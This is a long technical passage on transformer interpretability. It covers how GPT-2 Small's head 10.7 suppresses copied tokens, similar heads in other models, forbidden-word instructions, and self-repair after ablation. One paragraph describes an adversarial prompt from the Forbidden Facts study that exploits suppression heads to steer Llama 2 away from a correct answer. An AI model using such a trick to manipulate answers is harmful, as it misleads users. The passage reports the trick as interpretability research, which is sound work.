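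The score was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with the OV restriction alone, and 95.2% with the QK restriction alone, so most of the shortfall comes from limiting what the head writes. Discarding the contributions of 95% of positions lowers the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the head's important contributions come from tokens the model already predicts. Part of the OV shortfall probably comes from related words. When the head attends to "prisons", the restriction keeps only the push against "prisons" and loses some of the extra push against "prison".

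The account also fits best at the positions where removing the head changes the prediction most. When the researchers sorted positions into a hundred equal groups by the size of this change, the restricted head scored 88.1% in the top group.

### What 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression as at least 76.9% of the head's role on the training distribution. This figure is a share of a KL divergence, not of the head's output or of the times it acts.

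A score of 76.9% is compatible with a fairly large shortfall in what the restricted head writes, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If the restricted head did exactly the right thing everywhere, but only half as strongly as the real one, the remaining error in the logits would be half as large as the error from removing the head. The KL divergence would be about a quarter as large, giving a score of about 75%.

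KL divergence also gives little weight to improbable tokens. If an ablation halves the probability of the correct word from 0.1% to 0.05%, the loss at that position rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. The QK restriction probably disturbs such cases, because it keeps only the tokens the model predicts most strongly. The researchers say in their post that they used the measure widely before noticing this problem.

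They therefore repeated the comparison using the loss itself. The restricted head preserved 82% of the effect when measured by the net change in loss, which lets improvements at some positions cancel damage at others. It preserved only 45% when measured by the absolute change, which counts every departure from the intact model, whether it helps or hurts. That figure rose to 73.3% in the 1% of positions where the loss changed most. The researchers attribute the low overall figure mainly to the many positions where the head is of little use to the model. The squaring may also explain some of the gap, since KL divergence shrinks small errors and absolute loss doesn't. Copy suppression explains most of the head's average benefit, but much less of its effect at any particular position.

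A score is also hard to interpret without other heads' scores for comparison. When the researchers applied the same restrictions to every head in the last three layers, none scored as high as head 10.7, but many scored above 50%. They ran the comparison twice, once keeping only the negative components and once keeping the positive ones too. The second version would preserve ordinary copying, so a high score there doesn't necessarily imply suppression. Even so, a head can score 50% on this test without being a copy suppressor, so comparing 10.7's score of 76.9% with other heads' scores is more informative than comparing it with zero.

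According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers developed the ablation in cycles. They tried a version on web text, looked for cases that seemed to be copy suppression but that the ablation had missed, and adjusted it to capture them. They discovered the suppression of related words this way. This is a sensible way to work out a mechanism, but it means the final score measures how well a fitted description works rather than testing a prediction fixed in advance.

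Even so, the claim is unusually strong for a single head. Most descriptions of heads, like Wang and colleagues' description of the name movers, are based on one task and don't cover what the head does elsewhere. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that such descriptions leave out a lot. The paper examined the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. It estimates that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Head 10.2, for example, both copies digits and helps to complete web addresses. Head 10.7 is an exception if it has one main role across ordinary text.

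### The missing part of the query

The second step is the weakest part of the account. The QK restriction shows which positions matter, but it uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test how the head computes them. The simplest explanation is that the head attends to "love" in proportion to how much of the unembedding vector for "love" is present in the residual stream at "and".

To test this, the researchers recomputed the head's attention score for each token in the text, using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. They left what the head writes unrestricted. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. They say in their post that they had long believed the unembedding was the main input to the query, because every earlier experiment had been consistent with it.

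The result is consistent with the 95.72% from the QK matrix. The matrix shows what the head would do if its query contained only a prediction. Real queries contain much more information, and the head evidently uses some of it.

An improved version used the unembedding vectors of a token's variants as well as its own, and gave every token in the vocabulary a learned scale and offset for its attention score. This raised the figure to 61%. Large errors remained in 57 of 6,000 test cases, and in 39 of those the real head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues interpret these errors as copy suppression that their calculation misses, especially of names, rather than as a different function of the head. This interpretation is plausible, but the learned adjustments weaken the test. The result shows that token identity and prediction strength together carry much of the necessary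 information, but it doesn't show how the head extracts it.

The Mary-and-John sentences give a closer view. An attention score is the product of a query input, the matrix W_QK and a key input, so the head's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" is

q · W_QK (k_Mary − k_John)

where q is the stream at the final "to" and each k is the stream at one of the names. Because q is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, this preference is a sum too. The largest terms came from the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, as the account predicts. But when the researchers split each name mover's output into a part along Mary's unembedding vector and a part at right angles to it, the second part contributed slightly more.

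The unembedding direction still has a causal effect. When the researchers increased the part of head 9.9's output that lay along Mary's unembedding in head 10.7's query, head 10.7 attended more to "Mary". They don't know what the rest of head 9.9's output represents. Across web text, it tends to matter most where the unembedding direction does, which suggests that it is a second signal of the same prediction and not a separate reason to attend. They propose sparse autoencoders, which became available after their project, as one way to identify it.

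The gap is smaller on the key side. When the researchers reduced the keys to the effective embedding, the head's attention to its most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was 0.06 with a better approximation, which ran the earlier layers with each position able to attend only to itself and the start of the text. The head's attention to a word probably depends partly on the word's context.

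### When and how strongly the head acts

McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when head 10.7 will suppress a word, or by how much. Every text contains words that the model could copy, and copying them is often correct. Their account identifies which word the head will suppress if it acts, but it includes no formula for how strongly.

The head's effect may depend on whether the copied word is true. Ortu and colleagues studied GPT-2 on prompts that state a falsehood, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then repeat the sentence up to "is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the model towards the true answer, and Ortu and colleagues suggested that the heads do this by suppressing the false one.

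Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress falsehoods or copying in general. They strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention to the earlier answer, and true answers became more common, up to a point. With a very large multiplier, the model began to give answers that were neither the true word nor the false one. Strengthening randomly chosen heads did not have the same effect. But when the prompt stated the truth, the heads suppressed the true word as well. They make "English" more likely in the original prompt only because they suppress "Indonesian", the word available to copy. This result agrees with the account from web text, though the experiment strengthened the heads instead of removing them.

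The strength of the effect varies a good deal with the prompt's wording. *Competition of Mechanisms*, by Ortu and colleagues, began each prompt with "Redefine". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) tried other opening words in GPT-2 Small. Among answers that were either the true word or the stated false one, strengthening the two heads fivefold raised the share of true answers from 4.98% to 46.15% with "Redefine". The share reached 49.13% with "Assess" but only 30.8% with "Review". The opening word may change how strongly earlier layers copy the false answer, and so how much there is to suppress. Campregher and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the subject of the question, which the three steps don't explain.

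*Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for copy suppression, raises the possibility that the head performs a broader "prediction correction", of which copy suppression is only the most visible part. The OV matrix limits how broad this could be. It makes the head lower the logits of the tokens it attends to and their variants, so the head has no obvious way to correct a prediction unrelated to any word in the text. The broader reading remains possible within that limit, because the unexplained part of the query could carry information about the model's confidence or the kind of word it predicts, and either would affect how strongly the head suppresses a word.

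## Anti-induction and suppression heads in other models and tasks

Copy suppression describes one head in a small model from 2019, and the description would be more useful if it also fit heads in other models. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early sign that it might in their 2022 survey of induction heads. They found that models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that attended where an induction head would but did not copy the tokens there. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among several findings they could not explain. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

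### Induction with the sign reversed

*All's Fair in Love and Love* gives the example of a text that mentions Barack Obama and later repeats "Barack". An induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" and raises its logit. An anti-induction head also attends to "Obama" but lowers its logit, so the model is less likely to repeat the full name.

Olsson and colleagues identified the heads with two scores, both computed on random tokens so that knowledge of ordinary language could not affect the result. The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. It measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token in an earlier repeat, which is where an induction head would attend. The copying score compares how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in a sequence.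 It ranges from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the attended token. The unexplained heads had high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores.

The copying score calculation sets every below-average logit change to zero, so a negative score doesn't prove suppression. A head that greatly lowers the logit for "Obama" can score the same as one that leaves that logit unchanged and raises the logits for other tokens. The evidence for GPT-2 Small is more direct, since the Redwood Research team measured the logits and found that the negative name movers lower them for repeated random tokens.

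Toy transformers trained only on repeated letters develop heads with the same name. Each training sequence contains a block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, four times. In a one-layer model with four heads, two attend to the last few letters and lower those letters' logits. This usually helps, because a letter that has just occurred is rarely the next one. It fails on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, where the average loss is 2.31 instead of 1.24.

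The toy heads may work by elimination because there are nearly as many heads as letters in a block, so ruling out a few letters leaves few candidates. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer heads, so by this reasoning elimination should be of little use to it. Elimination still works for head 10.7 because it rules out only words that the model already predicts and that appear in the text, which are usually few.

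Another difference is that the toy heads lower letters that would mostly be wrong, whereas an anti-induction head in a repeated sequence lowers the token that actually comes next. "Anti-induction" is also used in a third, unrelated sense, for retrieving the token to the left of an earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the one to its right. In that sense, a model that reads "Barack Obama … Obama" performs anti-induction if it outputs "Barack", with no suppression involved.

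### Names and random tokens

A head could lower "Obama" after the second "Barack" in two ways. It could find the earlier "Barack" and lower whatever followed it, which would be anti-induction in the literal sense. Or it could be a copy suppressor, which attends to "Obama" only because earlier induction heads have predicted it. The two rules give the same result on repeated text but different results on the Mary-and-John sentence. There, the last token, "to", has occurred before in "went to the store", so literal anti-induction would lower "the".

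| Rule | "Barack Obama … Barack" | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the token that followed the current one earlier | Lowers "Obama" | Lowers "the" |
| Lower the token that earlier layers predict | Lowers "Obama" | Lowers "Mary" |

McDougall and colleagues gave heads in several families of models two scores. The anti-induction score came from repeated random tokens, and the copy-suppression score measured how much a head lowered the model's prediction of the indirect object in the Mary-and-John task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Head 10.7 had the highest score on both.

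The random tokens make a task-specific explanation unlikely, because a head that had learned to lower indirect objects, or names, would have nothing to act on in a string of unrelated tokens. The Mary-and-John sentences count against literal anti-induction, since that rule would suppress "the" rather than "Mary". Copy suppression accounts for both results because in each case other heads predict a token by copying it from the text, and the suppression head responds by lowering that prediction. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that a component can seem to use an algorithm specific to one task when it follows a broader rule.

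The correlation supports a narrower conclusion, because it holds only among heads that suppress in both settings. A head that suppresses repeated random tokens but not names falls outside that group and might be a literal anti-induction head. Some of the correlation could come from differences in how strongly heads write to the residual stream, since a head with large outputs can have large effects on any task. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the heads Olsson and colleagues found in Anthropic's models are copy suppressors. One test would be to remove the induction heads and see whether the anti-induction heads still attend to "Obama". A copy suppressor should mostly stop attending to it, while a head that does its own search should continue.

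### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppressors in GPT-2 Medium. They checked all its heads with the weight test that had shown head 10.7 attending to whatever token the model predicts. The two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John task. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't unique to GPT-2 Small, since the weight test uses no sentences, yet the heads it identified behave negatively on real sentences.

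Head 19.1, which Merullo and colleagues found in the same model, fits copy suppression less well. It lowers "John", whereas a simple copy suppressor would attend to "Mary", the name the model predicts, and lower that. Lowering "John" raises the logit difference, so head 19.1 is probably not one of the three heads that McDougall and colleagues ranked as most negative.

Head 19.1 does almost nothing in a second task, Colored Objects. In this task, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must then give the colour of one item. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is inactive, and usually gives the colour words less than 5%. It contributes only about 1% of the logit difference.

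When Merullo and colleagues forced the head to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. When they also forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, it rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Head 19.1 evidently lowers the logits of whatever tokens it attends to, colours as well as names, just as head 10.7 does. But a head that followed the model's predictions would have attended, without intervention, to the colour the model was about to give. The two heads clearly share the third step of copy suppression, the writing, but it is not clear that they share the second, which determines where to attend.

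The intervention also shows that the word "inhibition" is ambiguous. The label "S-inhibitor" would suit head 19.1 equally well, although this head lowers the logit of "John" directly instead of turning other heads away from the name. One of the three inhibition heads, 12.3, does some of both. When Merullo and colleagues steered the three heads towards the wrong colours, the heads that copy colours to the output gave those colours 8.7 percentage points less attention on average. The direct effect of 12.3 on the logits was too small to explain the benefit from the inhibition heads, so most of that benefit came through attention.

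Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, contains weaker copy suppressors. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding tokens. Copy suppression can therefore form without dropout or a shared matrix, though a shared matrix may strengthen it. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and a set of GPT models trained at Stanford, all of which use a shared matrix.

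### Looking for suppressors in larger models

*All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that no other head gave as clean a result as head 10.7 when the researchers projected its output onto the unembedding directions. They think that suppressors in larger models use other directions as well. Such heads would be harder to recognise, because direct logit attribution and the copy-suppression ablation both depend on the unembedding. A less clean result could mean either that a head suppresses less or that these tools measure its suppression poorly.

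The same researchers repeatedly found heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues in Llama models, Meta's open-weight family. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged, so a negative one means that the head writes that direction back reversed. A head that suppresses every token it attends to would have an OV matrix with mostly negative eigenvalues, so these heads are candidates for copy suppression.

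Other kinds of head can also have negative eigenvalues. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* describes heads in Pythia and GPT-2 that predict a word's opposite, and the largest eigenvalues of their OV matrices are negative. A head that turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot" reverses the direction that separates the two words, so that direction has a negative eigenvalue. But the head's main function is to raise the logit of "cold", not to lower that of "hot". To distinguish antonym heads from suppression heads, one would have to examine the logits of individual tokens and check whether the head attends to words that the model predicts.

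Model size may also change how widely a head's rule applies. Campregher and colleagues found that heads that favour facts over copied falsehoods are more specialised by subject in larger models. A large model could use several heads to do the copy suppression that head 10.7 does across all of GPT-2 Small's training text. No single head would then score as highly on a test using general web text, even if the model as a whole suppressed copying just as much.

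### Forbidding the right answer

Models trained to follow instructions sometimes have to suppress a word because the user asks them to. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They told each model to complete a fact truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word could be the correct answer, "California", or an incorrect one, such as "Florida".

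In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the correct answer, compared with forbidding an incorrect one, cut the correct answer's odds by a factor of more than 1,000. The factor was about 18,000 in the middle model and 6,000 in the largest. These figures exaggerate the typical effect because the researchers kept only facts that the model knew and for which the instruction reduced the odds at least a hundredfold. They wanted strong suppression so they could find which parts of the model produce it.

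The smallest model's final residual stream is a sum of 1,057 terms: the starting vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The researchers ran each fact twice, once with the correct answer forbidden and once with an incorrect one forbidden. They replaced terms in the second run's sum with the corresponding terms from the first, without recomputing later components. Replacing 35 terms, from 28 heads and 7 MLPs, suppressed the correct answer as much as replacing all 1,057. For the larger models, the numbers were 36 and 34. The other terms may still have individual effects, since some promote the forbidden word and may offset others that suppress it.

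No single head dominates. The most important one, head 9 in layer 18, multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 0.43 on its own. The twelfth-ranked component, head 27 in layer 31, multiplies them by about 0.87. Reducing the odds a thousandfold takes many such factors.

The most important heads resemble copy suppressors in their outputs. *Forbidden Facts* measures this with a suppression score. It feeds a token's embedding through a head's OV matrix, takes the resulting change in that token's own score, and subtracts the change in another random token's score. A negative average means the head tends to lower the score of the token it attends to. The top ten heads averaged −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the rest. The top ten also gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention, compared with 0.86% for the other heads.

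The model's replacement answers are also consistent with this. When the correct answer is forbidden, the model usually skips close variants of it and gives its next choice. For example, if it would normally rank "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order, forbidding "Football" tends to produce "Tennis". Head 10.7 similarly lowers the scores of a word and its variants, so the next candidate moves up.

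The heads' attention is harder to explain. The leading suppressors attend more to the forbidden word when it is also the correct answer, as copy suppression implies, because the model is then about to predict a word, such as "California", that appears in the prompt. But in another test, the researchers paired a head's query from a prompt that forbade the correct answer with its key from a prompt that forbade a different word. For head 9 in layer 18, attention to the mismatched word closely tracked attention to the original one (R² = 0.84). A head that responded only to the predicted word should have attended much less to "Florida" when the model was predicting "California". This head apparently responds largely to a sign that some word is forbidden, whatever the word is.

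The second-ranked head, head 29 in layer 27, depends more on which word is forbidden (R² = 0.35). It also tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt forbids something else. An adversarial prompt based on this tendency forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the model as an assistant "from California". The probability of "California" as the answer to the Golden Gate question fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the top suppressor head to its normal output raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also restoring four MLPs raised it to 94.3%.

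This is close to what a copy suppressor would do, since "California" was a predicted word and mentioning it earlier in the text made it less likely. The same trick worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers found no version that worked on the largest model, but they had analysed its heads less closely and say they may not have searched hard enough.

The heads also differ a good deal. Head 27 in layer 31 gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, so it must contribute in some other way. After a moderate amount of work, the researchers could not fully explain what determines where even one suppressor attends, and they concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics. Copy suppression is a plausible part of the mechanism, but the results don't support the conclusion that all 28 heads work the same way as head 10.7.

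### "Do not mention" and its side effects

An instruction not to use a word also puts that word into the text, where other heads can copy it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied this conflict between instruction and copying in nine open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each of their 5,000 prompts gives a topic and forbids a word with "do not mention", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was often more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest additions. The effect was strongest when the added text was about the topic and weakest when it repeated what came before. It was minimal or reversed in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

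The researchers call this ironic rebound, after the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ordinary copying could produce much of it. The comparison prompts omit the instruction, which is the only part that has to mention the forbidden word, so the mention alone could raise the word's probability. Prompts that mention the word without forbidding it would help separate the effect of the mention from that of the prohibition.

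Mann and colleagues disabled heads one at a time to see which were responsible for the rebound. They found that 29.7% of heads suppressed the forbidden word, 26.7% amplified it and 43.7% made little difference. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. In a model with more than 20 layers, the strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17.

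These suppressors probably work differently from head 10.7. Disabling a head measures its total effect, including its effect through later heads, so a head can count as a suppressor without writing against the word. Copy suppression also needs an existing prediction to act on. Head 10.7 is in the second-last layer of GPT-2 Small, after the name movers in layer 9 have written their predictions. In the model that Mann and colleagues traced, the first eight layers also tended to suppress the forbidden word, but there is usually little prediction to suppress that early. The heads in those layers more likely change what later heads attend to or copy.

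Head 10.7 lowers tokens based on the model's predictions, not on whether the tokens are forbidden. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes it as lowering forbidden tokens, such as those an instruction rules out. After "Do not mention love", the head would lower "love" only if the model was about to produce the word, and it could do the same after "Please mention love".

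## Why removing a copying head also switches off its suppressor

A copy suppressor acts on a prediction made by other heads, so it should do less once those heads are removed. Researchers saw this effect before they could explain it. Wang and colleagues had traced the Mary-and-John task to three name movers, and they knocked out all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

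Path patching on the damaged model identified eight backup name movers, the heads that now had the largest direct effects on the logit difference. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. The other two copied "John", one from its first occurrence and one from its second. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible, since disabling random parts of a model during training encourages redundancy.

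Researchers call this self-repair because later components make up for part of the effect of removing an earlier one. A suppressor can do this just by following its usual rule, even though the name suggests a response to damage.

### One copier and one suppressor

Suppose a copying head adds 4 to Mary's logit, and a later suppressor subtracts half of that in response, so the pair adds 2 overall. Removing the copying head also removes the signal that triggers the suppressor, so the suppressor's −2 disappears too and Mary's logit falls by 2 rather than 4.

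| | Copier | Suppressor | Sum | Fall in Mary's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | −2 | 2 | |
| Copier removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copier removed, suppressor held at its old output | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The copier's direct effect is 4 and its total effect is 2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

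self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

In the example, this is −2 − (−4) = 2. The suppressor accounts for all of this change, although it has added nothing to Mary's logit.

### The share due to the negative heads

In GPT-2 Small, several heads change at once when the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the self-repair is then

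share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over downstream heads i of (y_i − x_i)

Suppose the example also has a backup head, which contributes 0.5 before the ablation and 1.5 afterwards. The suppressor's contribution rises by 2 and the backup head's by 1, so their shares of the combined increase are 67% and 33%.

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task. This is a share of the compensation, not of the logit difference that the name movers supplied. The figure comes from one task in one small model, so the share may differ in other tasks or models.

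McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the negative heads' extra attention to "Mary" depends on the name movers. Without the name movers' signal, head 10.7 attends almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and head 11.10's attention to the two differs by only 0.0006. A head that attends equally to two names lowers their logits by similar amounts, so most of its effect on the logit difference cancels out.

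### Backup heads respond the other way

When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads, which raise the logit of whatever they attend to, attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit of "Mary", but only the backup heads take over the copying.

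McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights. For each of 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small, they calculated what a name mover would write after attending to that name. They then used that output as the query of a later head and ranked all the names by how strongly the head would attend to them. The copied name tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

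It is less clear how a backup head detects that another head has already copied the name. Most backup heads don't seem to rely on the obvious signal, the unembedding direction for "Mary", which the name movers write into the residual stream. The researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output along that direction as it entered the later heads' queries. This should have set off much of the backup response in any head that relied on that part, but it changed little for most of them.

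A second experiment gave a similar result. Strengthening the part of name mover 9.9's output along this direction made head 10.7 attend more to "Mary", as described earlier, but did not make the backup heads attend less to it, as expected. So the unembedding direction explains some of the negative heads' response but little of the backup heads' response.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that backup heads might also respond to signals about whether a task has been done. An early component may signal that the text requires a task, such as copying a name, and the head that performs it may signal that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the second signal never appears, and a later head with the same ability performs the task. This would explain why a backup head need not read the copied word itself, but nobody has yet isolated such a signal.

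### The Hydra effect and erasure by MLPs

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. They compared every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each removal.

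In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still have encouraged backup heads in GPT-2.

Late MLP layers also contributed to the repair, but in a different way. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the top answer. When the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted this answer, the MLPs lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure, and it matches the copier-and-suppressor example, with an MLP in place of the suppression head.

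They use a small model to separate the two mechanisms. An output y is the sum of a component x, which normally equals u, and a later response f:

y = x + f(x, u)

- With complete erasure, f = −x. The output is always zero, so removing x changes nothing, but x wasn't affecting the output in the first place.
- With complete self-repair, f is zero while x works normally and equals u if x fails. Removing x again changes nothing, although in the intact model x supplied the whole output.

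Measuring only y in an ablation doesn't distinguish these cases. Most real components fall between these extremes, as in the example where the suppressor removes half of what the copier adds.

At the middle layers of Chinchilla, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers removed early layers, changes in later attention layers mattered more, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the response came from MLPs that erased less. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

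### Single heads and normalization

Removing an entire layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on general training text. They used resample ablation and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted the result of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

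Part of the repair didn't come from any later head or MLP. Before the unembedding, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

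change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, S exceeded S′ on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. They capped the figure for each token between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values, and present the overall estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

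They also traced erasure to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama 7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair often made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. These neurons mostly lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

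### A response that exists before the damage

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, with and without the component, so it can't show whether a later head switches on when something fails or responds gradually all the time. To test this, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired each sentence in the Mary-and-John task with a copy with the two names swapped. They then moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on the original sentence to their values on the swapped copy.

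Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 responded along a nearly straight line, each contributing more to the correct name as the name movers' support for it weakened. An emergency backup's response should instead stay flat at first and then jump. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times that of the next head, the backup name mover 11.2. Head 11.10 did not follow a straight line, apparently because it receives much of the signal through 10.7.

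Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. This describes head 10.7 well, since it lowers Mary's logit in the intact model and lowers it less when the copying weakens. But "opposition" is misleading for some of the other six heads. Head 10.0, for example, is a name mover that raises Mary's logit in the intact model, and its slope shows only that it contributes less when 9.6 and 9.9 contribute more. The same could be true of the backup heads, which attend less to a name that other heads are copying.

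The evidence that responses are gradual is stronger than the evidence that they are exactly linear. The researchers predicted results at intermediate steps they had left out of the fit, but any smooth curve would predict those fairly well. They found similar responses when four larger models judged statements true or false, though there a curve fitted the intermediate steps better than a straight line. The results also don't establish the paper's claim that all self-repair has one cause. In the true-or-false experiments, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The difference may come from the method, because removing a head shortens the residual stream, and exchanging one normal value for another does not necessarily do so.

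A whole layer can also oppose the one before it in proportion to what that earlier layer writes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing that contribution sometimes made the next layer write in the same direction, partly replacing what was missing.

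This pattern can't explain the negative heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families where the researchers did not find it. The pattern is also strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, before most of the direct effects on the next-word prediction. But it suggests that later components routinely undo part of what earlier ones write, in many cases besides the suppression of copied words.

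### Less suppression to release in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into separate amounts. They removed retrieval heads, a broad class that includes name movers, and measured

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost when those heads are removed, and H is the resulting fall in the logit difference. R is the suppression released, B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten leading retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from normalization.

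The researchers then compared six Pythia models, removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The logit difference ended about 0.05 above normal in the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, and about 0.38 below normal in the largest, which has 12 billion. The largest model recovered less partly because it had less suppression to release. Before any heads were removed, its suppressors subtracted only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model.

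To check that these responses really caused the recovery, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their original outputs after somewhat greater damage.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in logit difference, all later heads free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with the main backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backup heads and suppressors held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

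In the smaller model, holding the suppressors fixed as well as the backup heads added 0.65 to the fall, so the release of suppression accounted for most of the recovery. In the larger model, it added only 0.14. Holding the larger model's backup heads fixed increased the fall by 0.30, so they still helped. But the net change in attention heads' contributions was only 0.07 logits, perhaps because the contributions of other heads changed in the opposite direction.

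The trend may partly reflect how the researchers identified suppressors. They counted exactly two in each model, using tests based on those that worked for head 10.7. If larger models spread suppression over more heads or write it in other directions, the researchers would have counted some of the released suppression as part of B. That would change the split between the mechanisms, but not the finding that the larger models recovered less overall.

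Another result seems to point the other way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five main induction heads from several models reading repeated random text. This cut the models' gain from the repetition by 3.6% to 63.7%, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium. But five heads are a smaller part of a larger model, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of damage. Other induction heads may also have been doing the same work before the ablation, in which case the small losses reflect redundancy rather than a response to the ablation.

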